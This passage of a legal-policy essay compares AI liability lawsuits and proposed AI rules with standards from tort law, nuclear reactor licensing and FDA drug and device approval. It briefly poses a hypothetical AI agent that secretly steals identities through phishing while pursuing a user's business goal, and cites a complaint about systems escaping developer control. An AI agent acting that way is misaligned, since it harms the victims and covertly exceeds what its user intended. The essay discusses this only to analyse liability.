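The claims about deaths and injuries are far more serious, and most are at an early stage. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, and lawyers working with the advocacy group Tech Justice Law filed four private suits, after a dozen earlier ones. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that a single California proceeding now combines many of the private cases. One of the new suits alleges that OpenAI's negligence caused the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). The states instead mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they weren't. A company could partly answer that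 charge by changing its advertising, without making its model any safer.

A widow has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had no way to learn of the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also raised a free-speech defence, which the widow disputes (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If the court accepts either defence, it may never have to consider how good OpenAI's safeguards were.

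### Stopping a developer before the harm

A court can issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, before the harm it is meant to prevent occurs. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. On 28 September he asked a state judge to bar the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He argues in the motion, quoted in *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), that OpenAI has publicly endorsed such an order and has asked the government "to tie them to the mast". The order would work like a licensing condition if an outside body can supply guardrails that satisfy the judge, but would be a moratorium on one company if nobody can.

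The motion was still pending in mid-November. By then, OpenAI had told Reuters that it paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would resume only with additional safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No court had ordered a pause, and it is unclear from OpenAI's statement whether the lawsuit caused it.

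Four nonprofits went further on 12 November, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to freeze frontier development. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful business practices, and they also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. The practices they want ruled unlawful include developing superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies know of no reliable way to control their systems. If a judge agreed and barred the companies from deploying anything they couldn't reliably control, none of their current safeguards would be enough, and the order would amount to a moratorium under a general business law that doesn't mention AI.

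The plaintiffs have to persuade the judge first. They quote an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% risk that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". A risk that large would outweigh almost any cost in Hand's formula, but the estimate covers a whole technology, and applying the formula requires knowing how much one precaution by one company would change the risk. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 13 November.

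A legislature can also let officials enforce a duty of care before anyone gets hurt. The state would then have to prove carelessness, but not an injury or its cause. SB 1047 would have worked this way if it had combined the wording of its August version with the fines in its June version.

### Liability without carelessness

For a few activities, reasonable care is no defence. A company that blasts rock with dynamite has to pay for damage to neighbours' houses however carefully it worked. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, applies this strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everybody takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. To decide whether AI is in common use, a court would have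 to choose which activity to consider, because more than a billion people use AI but only a handful of companies train frontier models.

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care, and lets the company decide whether the risk is worth taking. The developer that bought the $5 million safeguard still has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 billion loss. It would pay nothing for that loss under negligence law. Under strict liability its expected liability is $10 million, which a profitable company would accept. For the model with a 30% chance of causing the same loss, the expected liability is $3 billion. A company that hoped to earn $2 billion from that model would keep it off the market, and no judge would have to rule on whether it was worth building. This is why Weil prefers strict liability for the largest risks.

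The calculation assumes that the company could pay, and for the worst disasters it couldn't. The nonprofits' complaint cites a warning in Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing that the entire insurance industry may be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Weil mentions that a federal liability law could coordinate insurance requirements. If such a law required full cover for a catastrophe before release, and no insurer would sell it, strict liability would in effect become a moratorium. Congress dealt with this problem for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped liability at the most insurance the industry could get, as Kierans and colleagues explain.

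### Too vague, or usefully flexible?

In mid-2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws, Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argued for it. He wrote that norms around AI were still forming and nobody fully understood the technology, so it was too early to rely on existing negligence law. In his view, judges and state governments lacked the expertise to apply that law consistently, companies would face ambiguous duties in dozens of states, and small developers would suffer most.

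Weil accepts that experts disagree deeply about AI and that governments know little about managing its risks, but he draws the opposite conclusion. A regulator that must approve products in advance first has to decide which risks are acceptable. A court can wait for an actual injury, and the company's liability then grows with the harm it has done. Companies know their systems best, so the prospect of paying encourages them to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. He also answers that the basic principles of negligence are remarkably consistent across the states.

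He is less confident about reasonable care itself. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities through phishing emails, which the user could not have foreseen or detected. The victims would have to identify a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft and that the developer failed to take, and there may not be one. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, would make the developer liable if the agent's conduct would have been wrongful in a human and neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it.

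Frazier thinks the duty of care is too uncertain for developers, while Weil thinks it requires too little of them. Frazier is right that a developer can't know in advance what a jury will require. Hand didn't decide what tugs needed until four years after the barges sank. But that uncertainty doesn't necessarily favour the injured party. Walters lost partly because he couldn't say what a reasonable developer would have done, and most plaintiffs will struggle to do so when an industry has few settled norms. Frazier's objection would be much stronger against a law that required developers to prove their own care before release, because a company unsure what counted as enough couldn't release its model.

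## Reasonable assurance of adequate protection in nuclear licensing

Since 1954, the owner of an American commercial nuclear reactor has had to convince a federal agency that the reactor is safe enough before running it. Until 1975 that agency was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also promoted nuclear power. Congress then gave licensing to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The wording of the test has hardly changed in seventy years, although utilities built dozens of plants in some decades and almost none in others.

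Section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act requires applicants to supply whatever information the Nuclear Regulatory Commission needs to find that a plant "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The agency's licensing rules also require "reasonable assurance" that the owner can run the plant without endangering the public. (The FDA uses a similar phrase for medical devices.) Adequate protection is the level of safety the plant must provide, and reasonable assurance is how sure the agency must be that it will. The Act defines neither term, and most of their meaning has come from court cases and thousands of pages of technical rules.

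### Building first and proving safety later

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. The plant, later called Fermi 1, was a fast breeder, a type that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. The U.S. Supreme Court later described the AEC's safety advisers as "at best noncommittal" about the plant, but the AEC granted a provisional construction permit within seven months. Three labour unions objected, and a federal appeals court agreed with them that the AEC couldn't allow construction until it had made the same definite finding of safety it would need before letting the reactor run.

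The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electrical Workers* (1961). The AEC's rules allowed construction to begin with only enough information to give reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could run safely at the site. The full safety finding could wait for the operating licence. Justice Brennan thought this sensible for a technology changing so fast, because problems that looked insuperable might be solved, "perhaps in the very process of construction itself".

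The unions feared that once the company had invested heavily, the AEC would feel obliged to let it operate. Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same worry when Congress debated the Act. Justice Brennan answered that the AEC had no authority to consider the investment and that the company was building at its own risk. Even with an operating licence, the company could raise the reactor's power only in steps, each requiring a public hearing. Justice Douglas, dissenting, called the AEC's approach "light-hearted".

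The two-stage system avoids the catch-22 that the California Chamber of Commerce saw in SB 1047, since a company can build a reactor to find out whether it is safe. This works only because a reactor can't melt down without fuel. An AI model is less clearly harmless before release, because someone could steal it once it is trained.

Fermi 1 started up in 1963. In October 1966 a zirconium plate, added as an extra safety feature, came loose at the bottom of the reactor vessel and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. The operators shut the reactor down, and no abnormal amount of radiation escaped. The reactor ran again from 1970 and closed permanently in 1972. The unions had been right that nobody could be sure how the reactor would behave, but the legal test concerns public safety, and the AEC's judgement about that proved correct.

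### What counts as enough assurance

The next important case concerned Maine Yankee, a reactor near Wiscasset, Maine. During the licensing hearings, its opponents conceded that it met every federal rule and that a person standing at its boundary for a year would receive about as much radiation as on a return flight between New York and Los Angeles. But nobody had shown that such doses were harmless, and the opponents argued that the agency had to decide separately whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

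In *Citizens for Safe Power, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument. The agency had already weighed such risks when it wrote its rules, so it could presume that a plant that complied with them was safe enough unless someone showed a special danger. The owner still has to persuade the agency, but once the owner has proved compliance, opponents have to produce evidence. The court did not treat compliance as automatically sufficient, and it noted that the agency had also weighed the plant's risks against its benefits in an environmental review.

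The judges wrote that if a speculative harm could defeat this licence, the agency would have to refuse every similar plant "until, if ever" somebody could measure the harm. They added that the Act doesn't require "absolute or perfect assurances". The court used the hidden-ban argument to choose between two readings of the law, much as the Supreme Court did four years later in *Addington*.

Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but disliked the presumption. He worried that citizens' groups couldn't afford to gather the "staggering quantums of evidence" needed to overcome it. He also said that no rule can account for the risk that current science is "simply wrong" about how much harm low doses do. He thought the better protection was to keep it possible to suspend a licence later if somebody had reason to think the danger was greater than expected.

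In the same period, workers digging foundations for a plant on the North Anna River in Virginia uncovered a geological fault. The AEC's rules narrowed the question from whether the site was safe to whether the fault was "capable". A fault is capable if it has moved near the surface in the past 35,000 years or repeatedly in the past 500,000, if instruments have tied noticeable earthquakes to it, or if it is connected to another capable fault. After a twelve-day hearing, the agency relied mainly on the saprolite, a soft layer of decomposed rock across the fault. The saprolite was at least 500,000 years old and undisturbed, so the fault could not have moved in that time.

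A citizens' group, the North Anna Environmental Coalition, argued that the utility had to prove the fault harmless beyond a reasonable doubt. In *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1976), the D.C. Circuit rejected that reading of "reasonable assurance". The rules referred to operation without "undue risk", which leaves room for some risk, and their drafters would have said so if they had wanted the criminal standard. The licensing board had equated reasonable assurance with "a clear preponderance of the evidence". The court did not decide whether that was right, because it thought the evidence from the saprolite met even the Coalition's standard.

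The case famous for rejecting a requirement of proof beyond a reasonable doubt would have come out the same way under that requirement, because the agency had a question that geologists could answer and the site happened to contain good evidence. The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 used the same phrase, "reasonable assurance", but California had no equivalent of the 35,000-year rule. A developer who met every written requirement could therefore still not have known whether its assurance was reasonable.

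### Cost

In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule about backfits, the changes it orders at plants it has already licensed. Under the rule, it would order a change only if the change substantially improved safety and was worth the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued because the rule left open whether cost could excuse a plant from a change it needed just to reach adequate protection.

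In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down. Section 182 requires adequate protection and doesn't mention cost, so the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection is or enforces it. Another part of the Act lets the agency reduce danger further, and it may weigh cost against benefit when it does so. The court added that adequate protection doesn't have to mean zero risk. The NRC rewrote the rule, and in 1989 the court upheld the new version and declined to make the agency define adequate protection.

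The adequate protection standard differs sharply from Learned Hand's formula, under which a company may refuse a $15 million precaution that would avert $5 million of expected harm. If a reactor needs that precaution to provide adequate protection, its owner must pay for it or shut the plant. In practice the difference is probably less sharp, because adequate protection is undefined. A commissioner who thinks a measure is too expensive can conclude that the plant is adequately safe without it, and a court would find that conclusion hard to overturn.

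### Putting numbers on safety

In 1986 the NRC published safety goals, which come closest to stating how safe a reactor should be. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance per year of dying in an accident and a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying of cancer, so the goals amount to annual risks of about 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer.

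Deaths depend on the weather and on how quickly people leave, so engineers usually work with simpler benchmarks. Damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radiation less than once in 100,000. Suppose such a release would kill one in twenty of the people living within a mile. The yearly risk to each of them would then be

1/100,000 × 1/20 = 5 in 10 million,

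which just meets the goal for prompt deaths.

Nobody can confirm the core damage figure by watching reactors. By the same arithmetic as for the home battery, 95% confidence would take about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. American commercial reactors have run for roughly 5,000, and that record includes the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Engineers instead use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into steps that happen often enough to measure. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, both emergency generators fail on one such occasion in 1,000, and the operators then fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten. This sequence would damage the core with a frequency of

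0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000005 per year,

or once in 200,000 years. The analyst adds up all the sequences that anyone has identified. The total leaves out the ones that nobody thought of, and a loose safety plate is the sort of thing an analyst could easily miss.

*Affirmative safety* treats the core damage figure as something that reactor designers must show. For most of its history, the figure has been less binding than that. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) explains that the NRC used its risk metrics to inform decisions, not as formal requirements. A plant got its licence mainly by complying with detailed rules about pipes, pumps and containment buildings, and the NRC used the numbers to check whether those rules were working.

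### Two refusals

The agency has rarely refused outright to license a reactor. In January 1984 a licensing board denied Commonwealth Edison a licence to operate Byron, a nearly finished plant in northern Illinois. The board had lost confidence in the quality checks of some contractors, above all the electrical contractor, and without reliable checks it couldn't be sure that the plant matched its approved design. It did not find that the plant was dangerous. In May an appeal board set the refusal aside and reopened the hearing so that the company could present the results of a large reinspection programme. The licensing board approved the plant in October.

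The start-up Oklo applied in March 2020 to build a very small reactor, of 1.5 megawatts, in Idaho. The NRC denied the application in January 2022 because it had significant gaps in its information about possible accidents and about which components mattered for safety. Again, the agency didn't conclude that the reactor was unsafe, and it left Oklo free to reapply.

Both applicants failed to supply evidence that existed or that they could have produced. Commonwealth Edison could send inspectors back to look at the wiring, and the refusal was lifted within a year. Oklo's problem was harder because much of the NRC's rulebook was written for large water-cooled reactors, and Oklo had to work out for itself what a complete analysis of a very different reactor should include. A developer of a new kind of AI model would be closer to Oklo's position than to Commonwealth Edison's.

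### Why the same words went with a boom and a drought

Under the "reasonable assurance" standard, the AEC approved Fermi 1 for construction in seven months. Maine Yankee got its construction permit in October 1968 and was producing power four years later. Utilities had ordered more than 200 reactors by the end of 1974. Between 1978 and 2012, the NRC did not approve the construction of any new nuclear plants. The standard's wording stayed the same, so it can't by itself explain the change.

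Much of the drought in new reactors came from utilities ordering fewer of them. Orders fell from about 40 in 1973 to 4 in 1975, four years before Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity was growing far more slowly than utilities had forecast, and high interest rates made it very expensive to borrow for a plant that would earn nothing for a decade. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and 1978. The NRC kept licensing plants that were already under construction, including more than 40 in the 1980s, so applicants could clearly meet the standard.

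The period after 2012 points the same way. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 new reactors at eight sites, and the owners finished only two, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia. Vogtle's licence took about four years. Building the plant took more than a decade, and its cost rose from about $14 billion to over $30 billion. The other licensed projects mostly died because cheap natural gas and the prospect of similar overruns made them bad investments. (This evidence has a weakness. Companies that expected the NRC to be slow or hostile may never have applied, and a count of licences misses them.)

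The rules beneath the standard are a more likely cause of high costs. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered many changes, including at half-built plants, and contractors had to tear out and redo finished work. Even at Vogtle, the NRC now thinks that some of the design changes that needed its approval "may not have been important to safety", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. How much of the total cost comes from such rules is disputed. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that soft costs, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987, and that safety rules explained only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings. But some of those supervisors were there to satisfy the NRC's quality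 rules, so the two causes are hard to separate.

Litigation mattered mainly because it caused delay. The challengers in the Fermi, Maine Yankee and North Anna cases all lost, and the Union of Concerned Scientists won a ruling about backfits, which closed no plant. But a utility that has borrowed $3 billion at 10% pays $300 million in interest for each year of hearings, even if it wins. States could also stop plants that the NRC was willing to license. California has barred new plants since 1976, pending an approved way to dispose of their waste, and New York's opposition kept the finished Shoreham plant on Long Island from ever entering commercial service, although the NRC granted it a full licence in 1989.

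Demand and finance therefore explain most of the collapse in orders, and the detailed rules explain a substantial but uncertain share of the costs that prevented new ones. The wording contributed indirectly. Congress never said how much protection is adequate, so the agency could add requirements for decades without asking for new authority, and it can remove them the same way.

### The rewriting of the rules since 2024

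The ADVANCE Act of 2024 kept the standard of reasonable assurance of adequate protection, but required the NRC to adopt a new mission statement under which regulation would also be efficient and would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The NRC's *Mission Alignment* (2025) includes the resulting guidance for staff, who should not expect "absolute assurance" from companies, should accept an appropriate amount of risk, and should start with "yes" and look for solutions, though the final answer need not always be yes. Formally, this matches what the courts had said since the 1970s, but the guidance implies that the staff had sometimes demanded more.

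President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, went further. It declared that the NRC's mission includes "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", which partly restores the double role the AEC had before 1975. It also ordered the agency to revise its regulations wholesale, with thresholds that would focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks".

In March 2026 the NRC finalized Part 53, a new licensing route that companies may choose instead of the older ones. Under the older routes, risk assessment mostly supplements fixed technical requirements. Under Part 53 it is central, and applicants propose their own risk measures and targets and show how the design meets them (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). A company with an unusual reactor no longer has to seek exemptions from rules written for other designs, but it has to defend risk estimates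 that used to serve mainly as a check. Nuclear Engineering International reports that NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and think the cost of applying could fall by half.

On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page revision of its other reactor rules, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The revision would define which accidents a reactor must be designed to withstand, let applicants propose alternatives to many fixed criteria, and save the agency and the industry an estimated $1.86 billion. A companion proposal would delete the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as is reasonably achievable" even when they are below the legal limits. The limits would stay, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement*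 quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, describing the change as "raising the standard for regulatory clarity, not lowering the standard for safety", and reports that the agency said it would maintain reasonable assurance of adequate protection.

The NRC has not announced a new reading of "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", and it doesn't need one to make the finding easier to reach. Under the presumption from the Maine Yankee case, a plant that follows the rules is presumed to be adequately safe unless somebody shows a special danger, so relaxing a rule also relaxes what the finding requires. The opponents of Maine Yankee had conceded that the plant's discharges were as low as practicable. Under the July proposals, the owner of a new plant could obtain the finding without showing that its discharges are that low.

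The NRC has also reduced oversight after licensing. It has cut the resources for routine safety inspections at large reactors by about 38% and for security inspections by 50%, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). These plants have long operating records, so fewer inspections may reveal nearly as much. But the agency's continuing supervision and its power to suspend a licence work as safeguards only if it finds out about problems. The Supreme Court relied partly on that supervision when it let Fermi 1 go ahead on incomplete evidence, and Bazelon relied on the power to suspend a licence if new dangers appeared.

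Under a final rule from October 2026, a company can also cite an earlier authorisation from the Department of Energy or the Department of War as evidence that a reactor's safety functions work. Those departments can approve test reactors outside the NRC's process. The company must still explain how the authorisation satisfies the NRC's requirements and address any differences in the design or the site. This could help a developer like Oklo, because a working prototype is better evidence than a paper analysis.

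Some supporters of new reactors dislike the scale of the rewrite. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) expects and hopes for a surge of new licences, but recommends "narrowly targeted adjustments rather than sweeping change". Its proposals include paying for reviews out of general taxation and ending mandatory hearings.

The 1987 ruling on cost may limit how far the NRC can weigh benefits against safety. The executive order directs the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, and the July proposal would allow reactors in more densely populated areas if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it. The NRC can lawfully weigh such benefits when it chooses among sites that all provide adequate protection. Using them to approve a site that fell short would be much like what the D.C. Circuit forbade in 1987, and an executive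 order can't change what section 182 means. Nieh said in July that the commissioners would probably take up the final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

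## Substantial evidence and reasonable assurance in drug and device approval

When Congress rewrote drug law in 1962, it defined the central phrase, "substantial evidence", whereas it never defined the "adequate protection" that a nuclear plant must provide. Courts were already using "substantial evidence" for a standard that is much easier to meet, and they still do.

### One phrase, two standards

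Courts reviewing an agency's decision often ask whether substantial evidence supports the agency's factual findings. In *Consolidated Edison v. NLRB* (1938), a labour case, the US Supreme Court defined substantial evidence as "more than a mere scintilla" and as evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion". The Court repeated in *Universal Camera v. NLRB* (1951) that the evidence must do more than create a suspicion.

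The US Supreme Court's decision in *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) shows how little the "substantial evidence" standard can require. Michael Biestek, a former construction worker, applied for disability benefits. An expert testified that the country had 240,000 bench assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs that he could do sitting down. Her numbers came partly from her own labour market surveys, which she refused to show his lawyer. The hearing judge relied on her testimony and denied Biestek benefits for the years before he turned fifty. The Supreme Court held that an expert's testimony can count as substantial evidence even if she withholds her data. Justice Kagan wrote that the threshold "is not high", "whatever the meaning of 'substantial' in other contexts".

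In drug law, the 1962 amendments define substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that a drug has the effect its label claims. An expert's private survey would not qualify. The definition is stricter about the kind of evidence than about how convincing it must be. Congress chose "substantial evidence" over "preponderance", and experts need only be able to responsibly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect, so a drug can qualify even if some of them remain unpersuaded.

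A law that barred the release of any frontier model without substantial evidence that it poses no unreasonable risk could let through nearly every model or almost none, depending on how a court read "substantial evidence." If the court read the phrase as the Supreme Court did in Biestek, a developer could submit the opinion of a respected specialist who relied on tests that the company keeps secret. If it used the meaning from drug law, the developer would need a controlled study of each risk, and for some risks nobody has designed one.

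The low bar can also work against the developer, because in court review it protects whatever the agency decided. If the agency refuses a model, the developer has to show that no reasonable mind could have reached that result. A law could easily use "substantial evidence" in both senses, requiring drug-style studies from the developer but little more than a scintilla of evidence from the agency to support a refusal.

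### What "safe" means for a drug

In drug law, substantial evidence concerns only whether a drug works. The same section of the statute sets a separate test for safety. The company must run "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", and the FDA must refuse the drug if the results don't show that it is safe, or if there isn't enough information to tell. Read literally, this is a demonstrated safety rule, and Kevin Hassett presumably had it in mind when he spoke of AI models "proven safe" like FDA drugs.

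The rule is attainable because the FDA and the courts weigh a drug's risks against its expected benefits when they decide whether it is "safe". In the 1970s, terminally ill cancer patients sued for access to the drug laetrile. A federal appeals court sided with them, reasoning that "safe" and "effective" had no reasonable application to people who would die of cancer regardless of treatment. Marshall (1979) rejected this for a unanimous Supreme Court in *United States v. Rutherford*. He wrote that few if any drugs are completely safe, and that the FDA generally considers a drug safe when the expected therapeutic gain justifies the risk. A drug can fail that test even for dying patients, because a harmless drug is still dangerous if someone takes it instead of a treatment that works, and doctors often can't tell in advance which patients are terminal.

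(Marshall's own opening sentence on the law refers to "substantial evidence of the drug's safety and effectiveness", although his footnote quotes the statute, which applies the phrase to effectiveness alone. If the Supreme Court can blur the two tests, so can the drafter of an AI bill.)

Marshall also pointed to an exemption for drugs under investigation, which lets a company test an unapproved drug on volunteers. The law accepts that these trials can miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the formula used earlier for the home battery gives 95% confidence only that the risk is below 1 in 1,000. A drug that kills one patient in 10,000 could easily pass, and would then kill about 500 of its first five million users. The FDA weighs that uncertainty along with the known risks, and a drug with greater risks may need a larger and more certain benefit, according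 to the agency's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026).

An AI law that copied this standard would require every reasonably applicable test and then weigh the remaining risk against the model's benefits. That is much less strict than a fixed limit of 1 in 100,000. Someone would also have to decide how much a general-purpose model's benefits are worth. For a drug, that means comparing outcomes in patients who have the same disease.

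### The drugs already on sale

The 1938 drug law required companies to address only safety, and an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected. Congress tightened the law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off general sale in the United States under the old safety test, but the biggest change in the new law was a requirement that companies show their drugs work.

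Congress applied the requirement to old drugs as well as new ones. The FDA had let 9,457 applications take effect since 1938, and about 4,000 of those drugs were still on the market, along with thousands of copies whose makers had never applied. Companies had two years to collect evidence. The FDA then had the National Academy of Sciences set up expert panels, which evaluated about 16,500 claims. The panels found that 70% of the claims lacked substantial evidence and only 434 drugs, about one in nine, were effective for everything their makers claimed.

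Most of the products survived. By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 of them effective and 1,051 ineffective. A company could often keep a drug on sale by dropping the claims it couldn't support, or could run the missing study while sales continued. If the same standard had applied before release, the company couldn't have sold the drug until it had completed an adequate study. Legislators writing a new AI law would have to decide what happens to models that people already use, and developers would care a great deal whether those models could stay available while they gathered the evidence.

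One of the failures was Lutrexin, which Hynson, Westcott & Dunning sold for premature labour, threatened miscarriage and period pain. The FDA had allowed it onto the market as safe in 1953, but told the company that its studies were too poorly controlled to show that it worked. Hynson gave the panel a list of publications, one unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. Neither the panel nor the FDA was persuaded, and the FDA moved to withdraw the drug.

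Hynson sued, and while the case was pending the FDA defined an adequate and well-controlled investigation. Its 1970 rules required a written plan, a method of selecting and assigning patients that limited bias, a comparison with a control group, and a suitable analysis. Isolated case reports and "random experience" did not count. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the US Supreme Court endorsed these requirements and said that doctors' impressions, "no matter how fervently held, are treacherous". If a company could not offer a single study that met the rules, the FDA could withdraw its drug without a hearing. The Court thought the agency would otherwise never get through the backlog.

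Hynson nevertheless won its hearing, because a majority of the justices thought its submission was good enough to justify one. They also suggested that the FDA could reject a study without a hearing only if the study broke a precise rule. Whether patients were "suitable", for example, is a matter of judgement, and a company should be able to argue the point.

The FDA could also waive any criterion that didn't reasonably apply to a particular study. For a disease such as acute childhood leukaemia, which was then predictably fatal, a company could compare its results with the records of earlier patients. Although the standard was strict about testimonials, it allowed enough flexibility in experiments that companies could meet it even where a conventional trial would have been unethical.

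### From two trials to one

The 1962 definition refers to "investigations", and the FDA long took the plural to mean at least two. In 1997 Congress added that the agency may accept one adequate and well-controlled investigation plus "confirmatory evidence", such as results from a related disease. In February 2026 Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its centre for vaccines and other biological products, made one trial plus confirmatory evidence the default.

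In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) argue against the old practice of requiring two trials. They acknowledge that a second trial cuts the chance of a drug that does nothing passing by luck from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. But they argue that companies no longer test substances blindly, since researchers usually know how a drug is supposed to act and can check whether it does so in the body. They also say that a second trial costs $30 million to $150 million and can take years, and that two badly designed trials are no safeguard.

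The second trial matters more when fewer of the drugs that reach this stage work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial detects a working drug 80% of the time. After one trial, 80 working drugs and about 22 useless ones have passed, so more than a fifth of the successes are false. After two trials, 64 working drugs remain and probably no useless ones. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs work, only about 3% of the successes after one trial are false. Prasad and Makary are in effect assuming that modern drugs resemble those in the second example.

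In its draft guidance of June 2026, however, the FDA warns that a single trial at the usual level of statistical significance may not adequately guard against false positives when the disease or the drug's mechanism is poorly understood. The agency generally expects either a highly persuasive trial or strong confirmatory evidence, and its divisions may recommend a second trial in some cases. Goodwin's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) reports that comments on the draft were due by 22 September.

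Former senior officials criticised how the FDA had developed and announced the February policy, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. But according to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, the announcement may matter much less than it seems. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) supports this view. It examined every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017 onward, one was the most common number of supporting studies. Kaplan worries that the evidence for safety and effectiveness is getting weaker.

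The statute has required "substantial evidence" since 1962. Congress authorised the single-trial route, but the FDA decided how often to use it. An agency with that much discretion can also ask for more than companies expect, as the FDA did with makers of flavoured e-cigarettes.

### Devices and the breast implant moratorium

A 1976 law requires premarket approval for the riskiest medical devices, and the maker must provide "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. Under a 1978 FDA rule, a device meets the safety requirement when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks. The evidence must also demonstrate "the absence of unreasonable risk of illness or injury". Device law had therefore used "reasonable assurance" and "unreasonable risk" together for decades before California's legislators combined them in 2024.

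The rule accepts weaker evidence than drug law does. Partially controlled studies can't carry a drug application on their own, but for a device they count as valid scientific evidence, and so do well-documented case histories and significant experience with a device already on sale. Most devices avoid the test altogether because their makers need to show only that they are substantially equivalent to something already on the market. (The February draft of SB 1047 offered developers a similar exit when it exempted models that were plainly weaker than a safe one.)

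Silicone breast implants went on sale in the early 1960s, when no law required their makers to prove anything before selling them. In 1988 the FDA placed the implants in its highest risk class, and in 1991 it called on manufacturers to apply for approval. Its outside advisers found the companies' data inadequate but wanted the implants to stay available while the companies collected more. In January 1992 the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, asked for a halt to sales. That April the agency allowed silicone implants back only in clinical studies, while saline implants stayed on the market. The studies were open to women who needed reconstruction after cancer surgery but to very few who wanted larger breasts.

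Kessler explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the law puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, and that after about thirty years and perhaps a million patients the companies still couldn't say how often implants ruptured or how long they lasted. He did not claim to have shown that the implants were dangerous. Marcia Angell, the journal's executive editor, objected that the FDA was giving no weight to the benefits of cosmetic surgery. If a product is judged to have no benefits, no risk is acceptable and the standard is impossible to meet. Her argument applies to any test that weighs benefits against risks, because a regulator can turn such a test into a ban by refusing to count what users value.

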